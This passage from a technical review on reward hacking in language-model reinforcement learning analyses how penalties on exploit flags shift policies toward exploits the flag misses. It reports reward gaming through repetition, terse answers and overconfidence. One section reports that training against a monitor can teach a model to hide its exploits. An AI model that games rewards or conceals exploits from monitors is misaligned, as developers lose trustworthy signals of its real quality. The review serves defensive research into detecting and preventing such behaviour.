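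| Subtract a graded penalty | A small loss of reward in borderline cases, more for very unusual answers | No fixed minimum, but quality should fall as the penalty rises | Author's reasoning; Coste and colleagues and Miao and colleagues report gains, Ono and colleagues mixed results for ensembles |
| Set the reward to zero, or subtract a large fixed penalty | Training against a good answer | About 75% | Author's reasoning; the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the practice without error rates |
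| Relabel as a rejected response | A reward model that undervalues similar answers | About 90% | Author's reasoning; Bukharin and colleagues succeeded with pairs that were about 99% correct by their gold model |

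## When a penalty on flags becomes a new target

These precision thresholds assume that a flag stays as accurate as it was when the developer tested it. Once a flag lowers the reward, however, training changes the policy's responses, and the flag's accuracy can change with them. Let $u(x,y)$ be the flag score, such as the disagreement among reward models or the distance from SFT features. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the policy now maximizes

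$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An exploit with a high flag score becomes less profitable, but an exploit with a low flag score keeps nearly all of its reward, so training shifts toward it.

### Replacing one exploit with another

Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. Answers A and B are exploits, and C is good. The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{(r-\lambda u)/\beta}$, which gives these shares of its output:

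| Answer | Proxy reward | Flag score | No penalty | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exploit) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67% | 6% | 0% |
| B (exploit) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 24% | 78% | 98% |
| C (good) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 16% | 2% |

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty nearly eliminates A, and the average flag score falls from 1.42 to 0.35. But exploits overall fall only from 91% to 84% of outputs, because B mostly replaces A. No value of $\lambda$ brings exploits below about 83%, and raising it eventually makes them more common. This is because B has a lower flag score than C, the good answer, so every increase in $\lambda$ favors B over C. If C had the lowest flag score, a strong enough penalty would make nearly all outputs good.

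Penalties can therefore work well if the flag doesn't systematically miss one kind of exploit. The fixed penalties in *Countdown-Code* relied on a check that could identify which responses cheated, so cheating in a different way didn't avoid the penalty. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on programming problems outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

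An imperfect flag can work too if its errors are random. Suppose a yes-or-no flag marks scores above 1 and subtracts 3 points from each response it marks. It catches A and misses B, so its recall before training is 73%. At the new optimum, almost three-quarters of outputs are still exploits, nearly all of them B. If the flag instead catches a random 73% of each exploit's outputs, both exploits lose 2.2 points on average, and together they fall to 11% of outputs. Before training, the two flags have the same recall and neither flags the good answer, so testing their accuracy then would not show which one will work.

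Wong and colleagues found a similar difference in their programming environment. Simulated detectors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The real detectors' accuracy before training also did not reliably predict how well they would work during training. Four language-model judges scored about the same on a benchmark before training, but the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B.

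### Rewarding likelihood

The clearest experiment on this problem comes from Yoon and colleagues. In OLMo 3, lower likelihood given the request alone had accompanied lower quality, so an obvious remedy was to reward higher likelihood. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward:

$$r_{\text{direct}} = v + 0.1\,e^{\ell}\quad\text{if } v>0,\qquad r_{\text{direct}}=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

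Here $v$ is the share of the prompt's constraints that the answer satisfies, as checked by a program. The reference model computes the answer's per-token log-likelihood $\ell$ given the request without the constraints. Since $e^{\ell}$ is at most 1, the bonus is at most 0.1. The bonus is in effect a penalty on the low-likelihood flag with the sign reversed.

| Qwen3 model | Prompts with constraints met | Quality, out of 10 | Log-likelihood per token | Length, in tokens |
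|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Trained on constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Trained with the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised likelihood, but quality ended slightly lower than without it. The answers became long and repetitive, and the share of distinct token pairs in each answer fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7% afterward. Longer answers repeat more pairs, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The reference model can easily predict a phrase that has already appeared several times, so repeating it raises the average likelihood without adding content.

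A low-likelihood flag would catch many of the terse answers from the model trained on constraint checks alone, but the repetitive answers would have higher likelihoods than the original model's answers.

The bonus was small but had a large effect. It was worth about 0.02 at a log-likelihood of −1.50 and 0.05 at −0.68, while meeting every constraint was worth 1. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt, and Yoon and colleagues sampled eight for each. If all eight meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus. A flag with a small weight can therefore still have a large influence on training.

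*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used likelihood as the entire reward. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained to continue Wikipedia articles, and its reward was the average log-likelihood per token under a frozen language model. Human continuations scored −1.95, and the trained model's scored −0.19, equivalent to a typical token probability of 83%. When continuing an article about a historic stone house in Illinois, the trained model repeated the article's opening paragraph over and over. A language-model judge classified 1% of the trained model's continuations as human-written, compared with 73% of the human ones.

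Rita and colleagues' remedy was to match the score of a human example instead of maximizing the score. If $y_d$ is a human answer to the same prompt, the new reward is

$$R(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

The reward now penalizes scores above the human answer as much as scores below it. With this reward, the model's average log-likelihood was −1.94, almost exactly the human figure. The judge classified 33% of its continuations as human writing, up from 20% for the original model but less than half the rate for real human text. Bringing the signal into the normal range prevented the worst failure but did not make the text normal in other ways. Adjusting how the original model sampled its words, without any training, worked about as well.

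The same method did better on movie reviews, where the reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. Maximizing that score produced reviews that the judge took for human writing only 9% of the time. Matching the scores of human reviews kept this figure at the original model's 68%, while the share of reviews judged positive rose from 73% to 93%. A KL penalty did slightly better, with 74% taken for human writing and 94% judged positive, but the team had to search for the right penalty strength.

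### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, also rewards likelihood within limits, but it sets them without human examples. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The method then scores both answers given the request alone. The constrained answer's log-likelihood, $\ell_0$, becomes the lower limit, and the unconstrained answer's, $\ell_1$, becomes the upper limit. When $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

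$$r_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

An answer within the limits also gets zero if it meets no constraint. If $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, but answers above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

Suppose the limits are −1.6 and −1.0, and three answers meet the constraints. A one-word answer at −5.0 scores 1, a full answer at −1.3 scores 1.1, and a repetitive answer at −0.4 scores 0. Within the limits, making an answer more predictable does not raise its score.

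Removing either limit from the method brought back one of the two failures. These are the results for the same Qwen3 model, which started with a quality of 3.98:

| Training reward | Prompts with constraints met | Quality, out of 10 | Log-likelihood per token | Length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| No lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| No upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

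Yoon and colleagues repeated the main comparison in five settings, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on constraint checks alone raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the share to 34.6%, with quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraints met was less than half as large, but some of the larger gain had come from answers with little content. On prompts where the original model had failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with constraint checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF.

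A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With a penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the smallest model met all constraints on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training. CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on other tests of instruction following, while training on constraint checks alone beat them in only 14.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to answers that a language-model judge rated above average. This produced higher quality ratings than CALIF in three of four comparisons, but in all four, the answers met the constraints for fewer prompts. The training judge and the final quality ratings used the same instructions, which probably favored the judge-based reward.

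CALIF assumes that the reference model already answers the plain request well. If it doesn't, the limits reflect the likelihoods of poor answers. A much better but unusual answer falls below the lower limit and misses the bonus, although it keeps its reward for meeting the constraints. A good answer above the upper limit loses all its reward, and this could happen often. If a constraint hardly changes how the reference model writes, about half of the model's constrained answers would be above $\ell_1$ and earn nothing. In practice, the method worked despite this. Results changed little when the team estimated the limits from eight answers each and made the range slightly narrower or wider.

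The limits also don't test whether an answer is true, so a fluent but false one can get the full bonus.

### Rewards and penalties for length

Length rewards can also lead to repetition. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with known answers. They rewarded correct solutions more if they were short and penalized wrong ones less if they were long, so that the model would reason for longer on problems it couldn't yet solve. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

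Yeo and colleagues penalized repeated n-grams, applying the penalty to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response. The model then wrote shorter reasoning and did better on tests. But the repetition penalty had to be stronger when the model was getting few answers right, because the length reward then encouraged longer reasoning more strongly.

Setting an exact target length doesn't solve the problem. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that infers what a user wants and writes a query, points out that a model can reach such a target by repeating itself. Continued pressure for shorter outputs eventually removed the model's reasoning and made its queries worse. The report recommends limiting length to what the request needs and rewarding brevity only if the query is still good.

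A length penalty can also move the problem to a different feature, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues' policy became overconfident and less accurate. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reward

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs at each setting. At $\lambda=4$, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 100-token answer loses 4. The loss of accuracy appeared on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice ones, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would have missed it. With $\lambda=0$, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, which points to the penalty as the cause. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so leaving it out is an easy way to shorten an answer.

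### Keeping one signal out of training

Wong and colleagues found that training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its exploits rather than stop using them. Deng and colleagues warn of the same problem when they explain why they try to predict hacking before a run. A developer therefore needs at least one signal that never affects the reward.

In the three-answer example, suppose a second signal, held out of training, scores A at 1.5, B at 1.8 and C at 0.4. Training with $\lambda=1$ lowers the penalized signal's average from 1.42 to 0.35, while the held-out signal's average rises from 1.47 to 1.56. The difference suggests that the policy has found exploits the penalized signal misses. If both averages had fallen, exploits might have become rarer, or the policy might have found ones that both signals miss.

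The judge panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* was a held-out signal of this kind, since its scores never affected the reward. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, seemed tolerable on medical questions because it gave credit that most of the panel rejected on only about 10% of the rubric criteria. It was hard to predict from that rate that the panel would end up rejecting most of the credit the policy newly gained.

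A much stronger training judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the mistakes were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The paper acknowledges that the panel could share such weaknesses, just as every member of an ensemble can share an error.

In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language-model judges that had played no part in those runs fell by 30–34%. The margins of error are wide, but the held-out judges clearly weren't independent of the training judge. A developer who trains against a language-model judge would do better to hold out a different kind of signal, such as hidden tests for code or the distance between feature vectors.

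The self-internalization gap is another option when the reward comes from a rubric. Within each of the four main rubric runs, it correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97.

A held-out signal can also lose its independence gradually. Choosing the best of 20 training runs by that signal is best-of-N selection, which favors runs whose exploits the signal misses. Developers who use one held-out signal to choose $\lambda$ or the stopping point should keep another for the final check.

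### Measuring recall on fresh outputs

A detector's recall can fall even if every response it flags is an exploit. In the three-answer example, a flag on scores above 1 catches only A. Out of 1,000 outputs from each policy, the results would be:

| | Before the penalty | After training with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits caught | 665 | 58 |
| Exploits missed | 245 | 784 |
| Good answers flagged | 0 | 0 |
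| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 73% | 7% |

A developer who read only the flagged responses would see perfect precision and far fewer flags. Reading 20 unflagged responses would reveal the problem, because about 17 of them would be exploits. If exploits are rare, the sample has to be much larger.

Wong and colleagues measured such a gap in a task where the policy learned to add invented facts to short biographies. Their detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe was trained on data from other tasks. Either way, the 68% figure would have greatly overstated the share of hacks the probe caught during the run.

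Testing the penalized reward on old responses can be misleading too. In the three-answer example, the original reward ranks both exploits above the good answer. The penalized reward ranks the good answer above A but still below B, so its accuracy on those two comparisons rises from zero to 50%. Yet 84% of the trained policy's outputs are exploits. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a correction worked, moved the problem to another feature or lowered true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

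They recommend testing a correction on outputs from at least two policies, after best-of-N selection or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For a flag, the developer should also have people judge new samples from above and below the threshold. If recall has fallen sharply, increasing $\lambda$ may only push the policy further toward the exploits that the flag misses. It is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint and refit the detector on data that includes the new exploits.
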